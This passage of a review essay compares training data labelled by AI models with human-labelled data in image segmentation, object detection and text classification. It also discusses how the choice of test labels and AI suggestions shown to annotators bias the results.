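Labels that outline objects take people much longer to make, so there is more to gain from automating them. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe how Meta did this for a model that takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in a picture. The labelling system works as follows:

1. A model proposes phrases for a picture, including some for things that aren't in it.
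2. The current version of SAM 3 outlines the objects it matches to each phrase.
3. A checker accepts or rejects each outline.
4. A checker decides whether the accepted outlines cover every matching object.
5. If they don't, a person adds or repairs outlines.

At first, people did all the checking. Meta then used their verdicts to train versions of Llama 3.2, a language model that can also process images, and gave these models most of the work. To compare the machine checkers with people, Meta took pictures that several people had reviewed, set one person's verdict aside and treated the majority verdict of the others as correct. When judging individual outlines, the machine checker matched the majority 77.7% of the time and the person 75%. When judging whether every object matching the phrase had been outlined, the figures were 81.1% and 81.8%. The test measures agreement with other reviewers,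 so it wouldn't reveal a mistake that most reviewers share. In a new subject area, each pair of picture and phrase took an average of 90 seconds when people outlined everything by hand, 50 seconds when they checked and corrected SAM 3's outlines, and 23 seconds when the machine checkers took over the checking.

Carion and colleagues tested the resulting labels on food and drink. They kept this subject out of the training of both SAM 3 and the machine checkers, then used SAM 3 to outline items in new pictures. For unusual foods, they prompted it with a broader term that it handled well. They prepared the labels in three ways:

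- **Unchecked:** SAM 3's outlines as they were.
- **Machine-checked:** the outlines after both machine checks, with no corrections by people.
- **Human-checked:** the outlines after people had done both checks and completed any that were missing.

Carion and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on each set, mixed with an equal amount of human-checked data on other subjects. They tested between 1,500 and 750,000 new items and published the results as curves, without exact scores. The unchecked labels helped somewhat but remained much less effective than the others. The machine-checked labels were slightly worse than the human-checked ones when there was little new data, but caught up as the amount grew. The model trained on them eventually did better than the system that had labelled its data, which Carion and colleagues credit to the high-quality data on other subjects. Without that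 data, every version did worse, and the machine-checked labels fell further behind the human-checked ones, mainly because they still left some objects without outlines.

This is good evidence that machine checking can replace human checking in a new subject, but weaker evidence that people are unnecessary. All three sets began with SAM 3's outlines, so none was purely human work. Both SAM 3 and the machine checkers had been trained on millions of human verdicts about other subjects.

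A broader test in the same paper favours human involvement more clearly. The researchers trained a smaller version of SAM 3 on different combinations of data. The score in the table combines how well the model recognises whether objects are present with how accurately it outlines those that are. The maximum is 100, and people scored about 71.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing public datasets | 23.7 |
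| Public datasets and machine-checked data | 32.8 |
| Public datasets and human-checked data | 45.5 |
| All three | 47.4 |

"Human-checked" describes this data only loosely, because machine checkers approved many of the labels and people concentrated on the failures. Even so, adding just 1% of it to the public datasets gave a score of 34.0, higher than the machine-checked data achieved with roughly 500 times as many pairs of pictures and phrases.

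Part of this advantage comes from the choice of pictures. The human-checked data came from the same kinds of sources as the test, while the machine-checked data came from a single large web collection. But even on test pictures from that collection, the model scored 34.5 when trained with the machine-checked data, slightly below the 35.4 it reached with 4% of the human-checked data. A likely reason is that Meta deliberately sent people the cases its models got wrong. SAM 3 learned new things from those labels, whereas a large share of the machine-checked labels probably covered what it could already do. In the food test, where all three sets started from the same outlines, this difference in selection was much smaller.

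### Drawing boxes around objects

*Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of human and machine labels for images. All four researchers work for Voxel51, which sells software for managing and labelling image data, so they had some interest in machine labels doing well. They took four datasets in which people had drawn boxes around objects, removed the boxes, and had general-purpose detectors draw new ones using the class names. They then trained the same small detector from scratch on either the human or the machine boxes and tested it on human-labelled images.

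To score a detector, we have to decide which of its boxes are right. The usual method divides the area that the predicted and correct boxes share by the total area they cover together. A box counts as right if it has the right class and this ratio is above 0.5. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5, so it just fails.

We then rank all the boxes for one class by the detector's confidence and go down the list. Each time we reach a correct box, we calculate the precision so far. Average precision is roughly the mean of these values over all the objects of that class, counting zero for any object the detector never finds. Suppose there are four buses, and the detector's five boxes are, in order, correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The precision is 1 at the first two correct boxes and 0.75 at the third, and the missed bus counts as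 0. Average precision is therefore $(1+1+0.75+0)/4\approx0.69$.

The table shows this score averaged over all classes. The machine boxes come from the YOLO-World detector with a confidence threshold of 0.2, the setting Griffin and colleagues found most reliable overall.

| Dataset | Pictures | Classes | Trained on human boxes | Trained on machine boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | web photographs | 20 | 0.756 | 0.715 |
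| COCO | everyday scenes | 80 | 0.496 | 0.460 |
| LVIS | everyday scenes | 1,203 | 0.087 | 0.059 |
| BDD | driving scenes | 10 | 0.434 | 0.271 |

Detectors trained on human boxes did better on all four datasets. The difference was small for VOC and COCO but very large for driving scenes, where the best result from machine labels, with any labelling model and threshold, was 0.298. The tests used human labels as the correct answers, which may have favoured the detectors trained on human boxes.

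Griffin and colleagues estimate that labelling all four training sets would cost $124,093 at a commercial price of 3.6 cents a box, whereas YOLO-World did it for $1.18. They suggest spending some of the savings on a larger detector. On COCO, a detector with 9.5 million parameters scored 0.538 when trained on machine boxes, compared with 0.496 for a 2.6-million-parameter detector trained on human boxes. But the larger detector takes twice as long to process each picture, and it scored 0.588 when trained on human boxes. The suggestion is sensible for someone with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that machine boxes are better labels than human ones.

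### Why strict thresholds do harm

High confidence thresholds are common in self-training, but for bounding boxes they made the results worse. The table shows this for YOLO-World's labels on VOC, where people had drawn 40,058 boxes. Precision and recall measure how well the machine boxes match the human ones.

| Threshold | Machine boxes | Precision | Recall | Score of the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
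| 0.2 | 60,026 | 60% | 89% | 0.715 |
| 0.5 | 40,028 | 79% | 79% | 0.681 |
| 0.8 | 23,872 | 94% | 56% | 0.612 |

The boxes that best matched the human ones, not counting missed objects, trained the worst detector. Griffin and colleagues compared these three thresholds for eleven combinations of labelling model and dataset. In all eleven, the highest threshold gave the most precise boxes and the worst trained detector. The lowest threshold gave the best detector in nine. In the most extreme case, the labelling model Grounding DINO produced only 655 boxes for 70,000 driving pictures, and the detector trained on them scored zero.

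Discarding a low-confidence label has a different effect in detection than in classification. In classification, a confidence threshold removes the whole picture from training. In detection, it removes only the uncertain box, and the picture stays, with everything outside the remaining boxes counted as background. Discarding a correct but uncertain box around a car therefore trains the student model to treat the car as background. Missing human boxes caused the same problem in Reed and colleagues' photographs of people.

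Extra boxes seem to do less harm, and some of them are correct. Griffin and colleagues found machine boxes around real objects that the human labellers had missed, such as a person behind a desk. These boxes lower the measured precision even though they improve on the human labels. But a threshold can also be too low. At 0.2, Grounding DINO produced nearly 148,000 boxes on VOC, more than three times as many as the human labellers, and the detector trained on them did worse than the one trained on boxes from a threshold of 0.5.

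### Classes with no labels

In the driving scenes, some combinations of model and threshold left every "rider", "motor" (the dataset's name for a motorcycle) and "train" unlabelled. A detector trained on YOLO-World's labels scored zero on riders and motorcycles at every threshold compared, while one trained on human boxes scored 0.313 and 0.320. Trains were so rare that the detector scored zero on them even when trained on human boxes.

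The class names probably caused part of this problem. The labelling models were given only these names, and "rider" doesn't indicate that the class is limited to people on bicycles or motorcycles. "Sling", a class in LVIS, also got no labels from some models. Griffin and colleagues think more descriptive names would help but didn't test this.

Better names would not close the whole gap, because riders and motorcycles account for only about two fifths of the difference between YOLO-World's boxes and human boxes on driving scenes. Common classes also scored lower with machine boxes. Cars, for example, scored 0.524 with machine boxes and 0.739 with human ones. About 80% of YOLO-World's boxes were correct, but they covered only 25% of the objects that people had marked. Many of the missing objects were small or partly hidden by traffic.

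Rarity alone doesn't make machine labels worse. On COCO, a detector trained on YOLO-World's boxes scored 0.483 for toasters, compared with 0.297 for one trained on human boxes. This isn't strong evidence for machine labels, though, because the score with YOLO-World's boxes was 0.190 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.461 at 0.8. Scores for such rare objects probably vary a lot by chance.

### Why the results differ

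Human labels did worst on ImageNet, where the dataset's design allowed people to give only one class per picture. Yun and colleagues also tested COCO, where people had drawn outlines around the objects. They trained networks to list all the objects in a picture, using labels that matched each crop and came either from the human outlines or from a classifier's predictions. The human outlines gave slightly better scores than the machine labels, 73.2 versus 72.7 with ResNet-50 and 80.9 versus 79.0 with a larger network. The form of the label mattered more than who made it, since both kinds of crop label were much better than a human list of the classes in the whole picture, which gave 69.0 and 76.6.

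The second factor is whether the labeller can miss an object. A classifier gives every picture some label, so its mistakes are wrong names. A detector can also overlook an object, which is harder for another model to catch. A model checking an outline only has to look at the marked object, but a model checking for missed objects has to search the whole picture. Carion and colleagues found that their model for checking individual outlines usually did as well as people in a new subject without further training. Their model for checking for missed objects usually did worse than people until it had learned from a few thousand human-labelled examples from that subject.

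Labelling models also miss more objects when the pictures are unlike their training images. Griffin and colleagues blame this for the poor results on driving scenes, since their labelling models were trained on few pictures taken from a car. For data like this, paying people to look for missed objects would probably help more than paying them to recheck the model's boxes.

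## Do language-model labels train better text classifiers than crowd labels?

Classifiers trained on a strong language model's labels have done about as well as classifiers trained on the same texts with one crowd worker's label each. They usually did better when researchers used the savings to label many more texts. But they did worse than classifiers trained on labels that two experts had agreed on, even with more than seven times as many labels. These results probably differ mainly because the human labels were more accurate, relative to the model's, in some experiments than in others, although the experiments differ in other ways too.

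### From scoring labels to training classifiers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers who had the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation and which of six topics it covered. ChatGPT matched the gold labels about 25 percentage points more often than the workers on average, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Trained political science students produced the gold labels, and accuracy was measured only on texts where two of them agreed.

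ChatGPT also appeared much more consistent. Two runs gave the same label 91% of the time at the default level of randomness and 97% at a lower level, while two trained students agreed 79% of the time and two crowd workers 56%. But these figures compare one model with itself and different people with each other, so they are weak evidence of whose labels were more accurate.

He, Huang and colleagues (2024) objected in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* that such studies judged workers one at a time and skipped the usual quality controls. They gave workers a qualification test, removed poor performers between batches, and collected 20 votes on each of 3,177 sentence fragments from research abstracts. Workers sorted the fragments into five categories, such as "background" and "method". The best of eight methods for combining the votes was 81.5% accurate, compared with 83.6%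 for GPT-4. A well-run crowd can therefore come close to a strong model, but most training sets have far fewer than 20 votes per item. The task and the model also differed from those in the earlier study, so better crowd management may explain only part of the smaller gap.

Both studies scored the labels rather than classifiers trained on them. Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) had already trained classifiers on machine labels in *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, as had Wang and colleagues. Trained on 3,000 film reviews, a BERT classifier reached 87.8% accuracy with GPT-3's labels and 88.5% with human labels. With 6,000 GPT-3 labels it reached 89.3%, at about a tenth of the cost of the 3,000 human labels. With all 67,349 human labels it reached 93.5%. GPT-3 was right on 95.8% of the test reviews when it labelled them directly, so a shortage of examples probably limited the classifier's accuracy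 more than mistakes in GPT-3's labels did.

GPT-3 failed on a task with 64 possible labels, where the prompt had room for only one example of each. A student model trained on 384 GPT-3 labels had an F1 below 0.002, compared with 0.34 for one trained on 704 human labels.

The film reviews had been public for years, so GPT-3 may have seen them in training. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) avoided this problem by using 14 tasks from social science articles whose data was in password-protected archives. They adjusted GPT-4's prompt using 250 human labels per task, then trained classifiers on either 1,000 GPT-4 labels or 1,000 human labels. The table gives medians over the 14 tasks.

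| Student | F1, human labels | F1, GPT-4 labels | Precision, human / GPT-4 | Recall, human / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.74 |
| DistilBERT | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.53 / 0.58 |

Every student model performed better when trained on human labels than on GPT-4's. Pangakis and Wolken describe the results as comparable and report a median gap of 0.039, but the medians differ by 0.10 for DistilBERT and 0.13 for RoBERTa. Students trained on GPT-4's labels found more of the relevant texts but also produced many more false positives. Most of the datasets had several human coders and had passed peer review, so this was a harder test for GPT-4's labels than a comparison with single crowd votes.

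### Hostile comments on TikTok

Hakimi and colleagues compared machine labels with single crowd votes. They started with 277,902 German comments and used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to discard those that weren't about immigration, which left 25,974. GPT-5.2 labelled all of these. The researchers could then train the same student model on the crowd's 3,800 training comments with either kind of label, and also on the larger machine-labelled set.

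They trained four students, all small pretrained language models, ten times each from different random starting points. The table gives the average macro-F1 on test comments with majority-vote labels.

| Student | 3,800 crowd labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
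| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |

When trained on the same comments, three student models performed almost equally well with either kind of label, and ModernGBERT performed clearly better with GPT-5.2's. With only 530 randomly chosen comments, all four students scored higher with GPT-5.2's labels, by between 0.001 and 0.022.

The larger set of machine labels beat the crowd labels by 0.024 to 0.045 for three students. The exception, german-bert, got worse with more machine labels and finished 0.022 behind. Hakimi and colleagues don't explain this result. Someone who tested only one student could have reached the opposite conclusion.

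The larger set of machine labels cost about a tenth as much as the crowd labels ($28 against $316), plus about $6 for filtering. GPT-5.2's labels for just the 3,800 comments cost about $4. Both approaches also needed about $100 of crowd labels for the 1,200 test comments. These figures exclude the work of writing and testing the instructions.

Differences between workers probably made the crowd's training labels less reliable. In the main round, one worker marked 37% of comments as hostile, while three others marked 16% or 17%. The strictest worker's extra hostile labels were concentrated on certain subjects. On comments about welfare and economic competition, this worker marked 65% as hostile, and the other five marked between 18% and 33%. Each training comment had only one vote, so its label depended partly on who read it. GPT-5.2 applied one standard to every comment, although it was also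 stricter than the crowd. Of the 5,000 comments that people had also labelled, it marked 28.1% as hostile, compared with the crowd's 22.8%.

Students trained on machine labels made a larger share of their mistakes with high confidence. With crowd labels, between 2% and 14% of a student's errors had a confidence above 90%. With the large set of GPT-5.2 labels, the range was 11% to 30%. A moderation team that checks only low-confidence predictions would therefore miss a larger share of the errors from students trained on machine labels. Conflicting crowd labels may lower a student's confidence on disputed comments. But the machine-labelled set was 6.5 times as large, and the extra training could have raised confidence by itself.

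### How the question is put

The model and the prompt's wording both affected the results. Hakimi and colleagues also used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and tried GPT-5.2 with a single question asking whether a comment was anti-immigrant. The next table gives scores averaged over the four students.

| Source of labels | Match with gold labels | Macro-F1, 3,800 labels | Macro-F1, about 25,000 labels |
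|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one vote each | | 0.732 | |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 84.4% | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 80.3% | 0.710 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, reasoning off | 78.9% | 0.710 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 77.3% | 0.706 | 0.745 |

With 3,800 labels, only GPT-5.2 with two questions did about as well as the crowd. With a single question, it marked 40% of the 5,000 comments as hostile, apparently because it treated negative remarks that mentioned immigration as attacks on immigrants. For comments about welfare and economic competition, splitting the question cut the share marked as hostile from 62% to 34%, close to the crowd's rate. Splitting it didn't help with comments about border control. With either prompt, GPT-5.2 marked these as hostile far more often than people did.

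Hakimi and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that the advantage of large-scale machine labelling depends on the two-question version. With about 25,000 labels, the single-question version also beat the crowd labels for three of the four students, and for german-bert it was only 0.001 behind. The wording mattered most when there were few labels.

The two prompts differed in language and wording as well as in the number of questions. The single-question prompt was in English and included opposition to immigration policies in its definition of anti-immigrant, while the two-question prompt used the workers' German guidelines, with a question about whether the comment portrayed people negatively. The gold labels came from people who had answered the same two questions, which gave the two-question prompt a further advantage. The experiment therefore supports giving the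 model the workers' instructions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the question.

### Cybersecurity tweets

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with better human labels. Two cybersecurity experts labelled the same 2,000 tweets according to whether they contained concrete information about a threat, such as a named piece of malware. The experts agreed closely (kappa 0.89). The researchers dropped the 103 tweets on which the experts disagreed, set aside 400 for testing and kept 1,497 for training. Llama-3.3-70B labelled another 11,451 tweets. Choosing the model and labelling the tweets cost under 70 cents in total.

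They trained four students, all pretrained on cybersecurity text, five times each. The scores are F1 in percent.

| Student | 1,497 expert labels | 1,497 machine labels | 11,451 machine labels | Expert labels plus 11,451 machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 95.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| CySecBERT | 95.1 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| SecRoBERTa | 93.5 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| SecureBERT-2.0 | 94.7 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 94.5 |

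Training on the expert labels gave scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than training on an equal number of machine labels, and 1.1 to 2.3 points higher than training on 7.6 times as many. Adding the machine labels to the expert ones lowered the score for three of the four students, although SecureBERT-2.0's drop of 0.2 points was well within the variation between runs.

Training on more machine labels helped, but the labelling model's own mistakes probably limited the improvement. On 400 of the experts' training tweets, Llama had an F1 of 92.3%. The classifiers trained on its full set of labels scored between 92.4% and 93.3% on the test tweets, so they were roughly as good as Llama.

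The comparison favours the expert labels in two ways. The two sets of the same size contained different tweets, and the experts' set excluded its most doubtful cases while the machine's did not. The test set also excluded doubtful cases, so the students were never tested on tweets that divided the experts. The test set was also small, at 400 tweets. For CTI-BERT, the three-point accuracy gap between expert labels and the full machine-labelled set amounts to 12 tweets. All four students showed a gap in the same direction, but they were tested on the same tweets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate tests would be.

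### Does the quality of the human labels explain the difference?

The crowd workers who labeled the TikTok data agreed only moderately (alpha was 0.43 to 0.49), and each training label was a single worker's vote. For the cybersecurity data, two experts had to agree on each label. Machine labels could plausibly match single crowd votes but not labels that two experts agreed on.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose there are two possible labels and each worker is right with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two workers then agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$. On the TikTok test comments, pairs of workers agreed 80% of the time, which gives $a\approx0.89$. The majority of three such workers would be right about 96% of the time. Since GPT-5.2 matched the majority on 84.4% of comments, its accuracy would be about 87%, almost the same as a single worker's 89%.

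The cybersecurity experts agreed on about 95% of tweets, which gives $a\approx0.97$. When two such people agree, both are wrong less than one time in a thousand. Llama matched their agreed labels on 90% of tweets. So the human labels were about 2 points more accurate than the machine's in the first study and about 10 points more accurate in the second. These figures probably overstate the humans' accuracy, because the calculation counts a mistake that two people share as a correct answer. Still, they fit the results: students did about equally well with either set of labels in the first study, and better with expert labels in the second.

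The quality of the human labels can't be the whole explanation, because the quality of the model's labels matters too. The same crowd labels that roughly tied with GPT-5.2's beat an equal number of Qwen3.5's for all four students. The labelling models in the two studies also differed greatly in capability. Kurniawan and colleagues made their labels with Llama-3.3-70B, which Hakimi and colleagues used only to discard off-topic comments. A stronger model might have come closer to the cybersecurity experts.

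The instructions also differed. GPT-5.2 received the guidelines written for the crowd, while Llama received one general prompt that the researchers also used on two older datasets with different definitions of a relevant tweet. On one of these, Llama's F1 was only 72%. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that some of the tweets it missed were relevant under that dataset's definition but not under the prompt's.

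The tasks also differ in how subjective they are. People can reasonably disagree about whether a sarcastic comment is hostile, but whether a tweet names a piece of malware is usually clearer. High agreement in the second study may therefore reflect an easier question as well as better labellers. To separate these effects, a study would have to collect crowd, expert and machine labels for the same texts and train the same student models on each, which none of these studies did.

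### When the task needs an expert

In specialist subjects, language models have often disagreed with experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on five expert-labelled datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, giving them the annotation guidelines for each. With a plain prompt, four models matched the experts on 64% to 69% of items on average. Results varied widely between tasks, and the best model scored 86.5% on one legal dataset and 47% on another.

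Asking the four models to reason step by step lowered each one's average by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Letting three models see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, raised accuracy on all five datasets. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first answer, even when another model had the right one. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't reflect what language models can do now. They still show that models that perform well in professional exams may apply an expert's labelling rules poorly.

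Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, found that models given identical instructions can make very different mistakes. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label passages from company accounts as "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable" for particular international accounting rules. The three models agreed on 11,161 of 20,000 rule-passage pairs, and human analysts labelled nearly all the rest.

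On these disputed pairs, GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" 95.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the analysts. Its labels were highly consistent but matched the analysts' on only 18% of pairs, compared with 67% for Claude and 74% for Gemini. The prompt may have contributed. The models were instructed to answer "not complied" if any required information was missing, and GPT-4.1 seems to have done this even when the rule didn't apply.

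The analysts had trouble with these cases too. Their kappa was only 0.39 on 161 pairs that all three labelled. This is lower than the TikTok workers' figures, but it doesn't show that the analysts were worse labellers, because the researchers had chosen pairs on which the models already disagreed.

Akasukpe and colleagues then trained two versions of a search model that finds the passages relevant to a rule, using either 1,616 pairs labelled by the analysts or 4,930 pairs on which the three models agreed. Human labels did slightly better on rules that had appeared in training, and machine labels did better on new ones. In one version, the relevant passage was among the first 15 results for 48% of new rules with machine labels and 32% with human labels. In the other, the figures were 40% and 36%. There were only 25 new rules, so the larger gap is about four rules, and all the confidence intervals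 overlapped. The results fit the idea that noisy human labels have no clear advantage, but the test is weak because the machine-labelled set was three times as large and contained the easier pairs.

A study of software flaws more clearly favours expert labels. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) trained a classifier to read a description of a flaw and list which of 57 techniques an attacker might use to exploit it. Specialists had labelled 1,207 flaws by hand. The researchers measured how well different models and prompts agreed with the specialists, then tried to label more flaws with Qwen3.5. On 30 test flaws, a more assertive prompt raised the F1 of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 0.31 to 0.34, while the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reached 0.47. On the full test set of 121 flaws, however, the larger model's F1 was only 0.39, slightly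 below the 0.41 that the classifier already achieved.

The table shows the share of the specialists' techniques that appeared among the classifier's top five suggestions, along with macro-F1, which gives rare and common techniques equal weight. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Training data | Techniques found in top five | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 243 expert-labelled flaws | 55.6% | 0.114 |
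| 972 expert-labelled flaws | 67.3% | 0.177 |
| The same 972 and 297 machine-labelled flaws | 65.5% | 0.169 |
| The same 972 and 984 machine-labelled flaws | 65.1% | 0.151 |

More expert labels kept improving the classifier. Doubling the training set with machine labels did not reliably improve the classifier's top five suggestions and made it worse at recognising rare techniques. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy suggest that the model's labelling mistakes were concentrated on the rare techniques, which most needed extra examples.

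They reached this result only on the third attempt. A single run suggested that the machine labels were harmful, and a comparison over five runs suggested that they helped. Both comparisons saved the classifier after each of 40 passes through the data and reported the version that scored best on the test set. The test set had only 119 usable examples, so luck had a large effect on which version scored best. Three runs with identical data and settings found 63.6%, 68.3% and 68.5% of the techniques, a spread larger than the effect they were trying to measure. For the third attempt, they chose the version using separate validation data, which gave the figures in the table. Hakimi and colleagues and Kurniawan and colleagues also kept their test sets out of model selection, so their gaps of a few points don't have this flaw.

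## Which test labels can settle the comparison fairly?

The comparison is fair only if the test labels come from neither of the sources being compared. A student model learns the quirks of the source that labelled its training data, so it tends to score best when the same source also labelled the test data. Most of the studies so far used human test labels, which can favour human training labels. Testing each student on labels from the source it was trained on is also unfair, because it favours the source whose labels are easier to predict.

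### Each source favours its own student

Suppose people and a model label the same comments as hostile or not hostile. Under their rules, people label the 20% of comments that demand stricter border controls "not hostile", and the model labels them "hostile". The model always follows its rule, while people make random slips on 10% of all comments. We train one student model on each set of labels, and each student learns its source's rule perfectly, without the slips. These are the students' scores on new comments that both sources have labelled.

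| Student | Human test labels | Machine test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 90% | 80% |
| Trained on machine labels | 74% | 100% |

On the human test, the student trained on human labels scores 16 points higher than the one trained on machine labels, and on the machine test it scores 20 points lower. If we test each student on its own kind of label, the machine-trained student scores 100% and the human-trained student 90%, but this gap only reflects the slips in the human test labels. These numbers would be the same whichever rule was right, so someone else has to decide whether the border-control comments are hostile before we can tell which student is better.

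The choice of test labels can change real scores just as much. In *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling* (2023), a model that picks out key phrases in English text had an F1 of 0.705 against human labels and 0.392 against GPT-4 labels. For French, the scores were 0.765 and 0.661.

Language models show a similar bias when they judge free-text answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three language models answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against one another. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judged their own two students, each favoured the one it had taught. In the worst case, a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge was on average 27.9% above the mean for the two judges. A student that won half its comparisons overall would win about 64% when its teacher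 judged and 36% when the other model did. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no such bias towards their own students, so the bias depends on the pair of models.

### GPT-4 and cognitive distortions

Cognitive distortions are habits of biased thinking, such as assuming without evidence that other people think badly of you. Shreevastava and Foltz (2021), in *Detecting Cognitive Distortions from Patient-Therapist Interactions*, had people label messages to online therapists with one of ten distortions or "no distortion", and optionally a second distortion. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, relabelled 2,530 of these messages with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

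They ran each model five times on every message, at two levels of randomness and with two prompts. They kept a label if it appeared in at least four of the five runs, and dropped messages with no such label. They then trained a small language model, MentalRoBERTa, on either the original labels or the machine labels, five times each. The table gives MentalRoBERTa's F1, weighted by class frequency, for GPT-4 at the lower randomness with the prompt that allowed at most two distortions.

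| Task | Trained and tested on human labels | Trained and tested on GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message distorted? | 0.768 | 0.838 |
| Which distortion is the main one? | 0.384 | 0.559 |
| Which distortions are present? | 0.311 | 0.575 |

The students trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher on all three tasks, but each student was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, as in the 100% to 90% comparison above. Sharma and colleagues say these scores are only indicative. They try to make them comparable by applying the formula for Cohen's kappa to the F1 scores, using the score from guessing each class at its usual rate as the chance level. After this correction, GPT-4's labels still lead on the main distortion, by 0.44 to 0.26.

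The correction accounts for some sets of labels being easier to guess because a few classes dominate, but it can't detect wrong labels. A student that learned Ann's swapped bird names would get a perfect corrected score on a test Ann had labelled.

Dropping the messages that GPT-4 labelled inconsistently probably helped its labels too. The researchers removed the same messages from the human-labelled data, so both student models were tested on the same texts. But this removed the messages whose machine labels were hardest to predict and kept those on which people had disagreed.

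### Repeating one model and comparing two people

GPT-4's five runs agreed with one another at a kappa of up to 0.78, while two human annotators had agreed on 33.7% of about 730 messages. These figures are on different scales. The 33.7% is the share of messages to which both people gave the same main label, out of eleven. The 0.78 corrects for chance agreement and averages the results of a separate yes-or-no question for each label.

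We can roughly compare the two people's agreement with the agreement among GPT-4's runs by using kappa for whether a message is distorted at all. The two people agreed on this 61% of the time. If each of them marked 39.2% of messages as undistorted, the share in the whole dataset, we would expect them to agree on $0.392^2+0.608^2\approx52.3\%$ by chance. Their kappa would then be $(0.610-0.523)/(1-0.523)\approx0.18$. The kappa for GPT-4's runs on "no distortion" was 0.93.

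GPT-4 agreed with itself far more consistently than the two people agreed with each other. But, like Gilardi and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT, this compares one model with itself and two different people with each other. We expect a person who answers twice to agree with herself more often than with a colleague, because she uses the same understanding of the categories both times. A model's repeatability also depends on how much randomness the researcher allows. At the higher randomness setting, with the same prompt, GPT-4's kappa fell to 0.73 and GPT-4o's was only 0.52. Sharma and colleagues point out that at zero randomness the runs would agree trivially.

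Comparing two models is closer to comparing two people, and the machine labels look much less consistent in that comparison. With the same prompt and the lower randomness setting, GPT-4 labeled 959 of the 2,530 messages "emotional reasoning" and GPT-4o labeled 296, so their final labels must have differed on at least 663 messages.

Three psychology experts, one of them a co-author, then reviewed 101 messages for which GPT-4's labels and the original labels did not overlap. They saw both sets in random order without knowing which was which. Each expert chose the two sources about equally often, although one rejected both sets for 45% of the messages. Agreement among the experts was low (kappa = 0.20).

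The study is evidence that GPT-4's labels are repeatable and that a small model can learn to predict them more easily than the human labels. It is still unclear whether GPT-4's labels are more accurate, and it might be impossible to tell from these messages, because many of them describe events or feelings without stating the writer's thoughts. A therapist would normally ask more questions before naming a distortion.

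### When people see the machine's answer first

A cheap way to get test labels is to let a model label the test set and have people correct it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels. They recruited 410 people through Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly 200 excerpts about vaccine decisions in New York. Each excerpt could have several of 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

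One group labeled without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. In the groups that saw the suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format.

The researchers then used the majority labels to score GPT-4. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1, and Llama's F1 rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79.

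Some of this rise could be real improvement, since the suggestions may have helped people notice labels they had overlooked. I doubt this explains most of the rise.

 GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62, yet people moved towards whichever model's suggestions they had seen.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. People working alone found "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found it in 19. Agreement also rose. All five labellers endorsed 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without help and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A researcher who treated high agreement as a sign of good test labels would have preferred the set that GPT-4 had influenced more.

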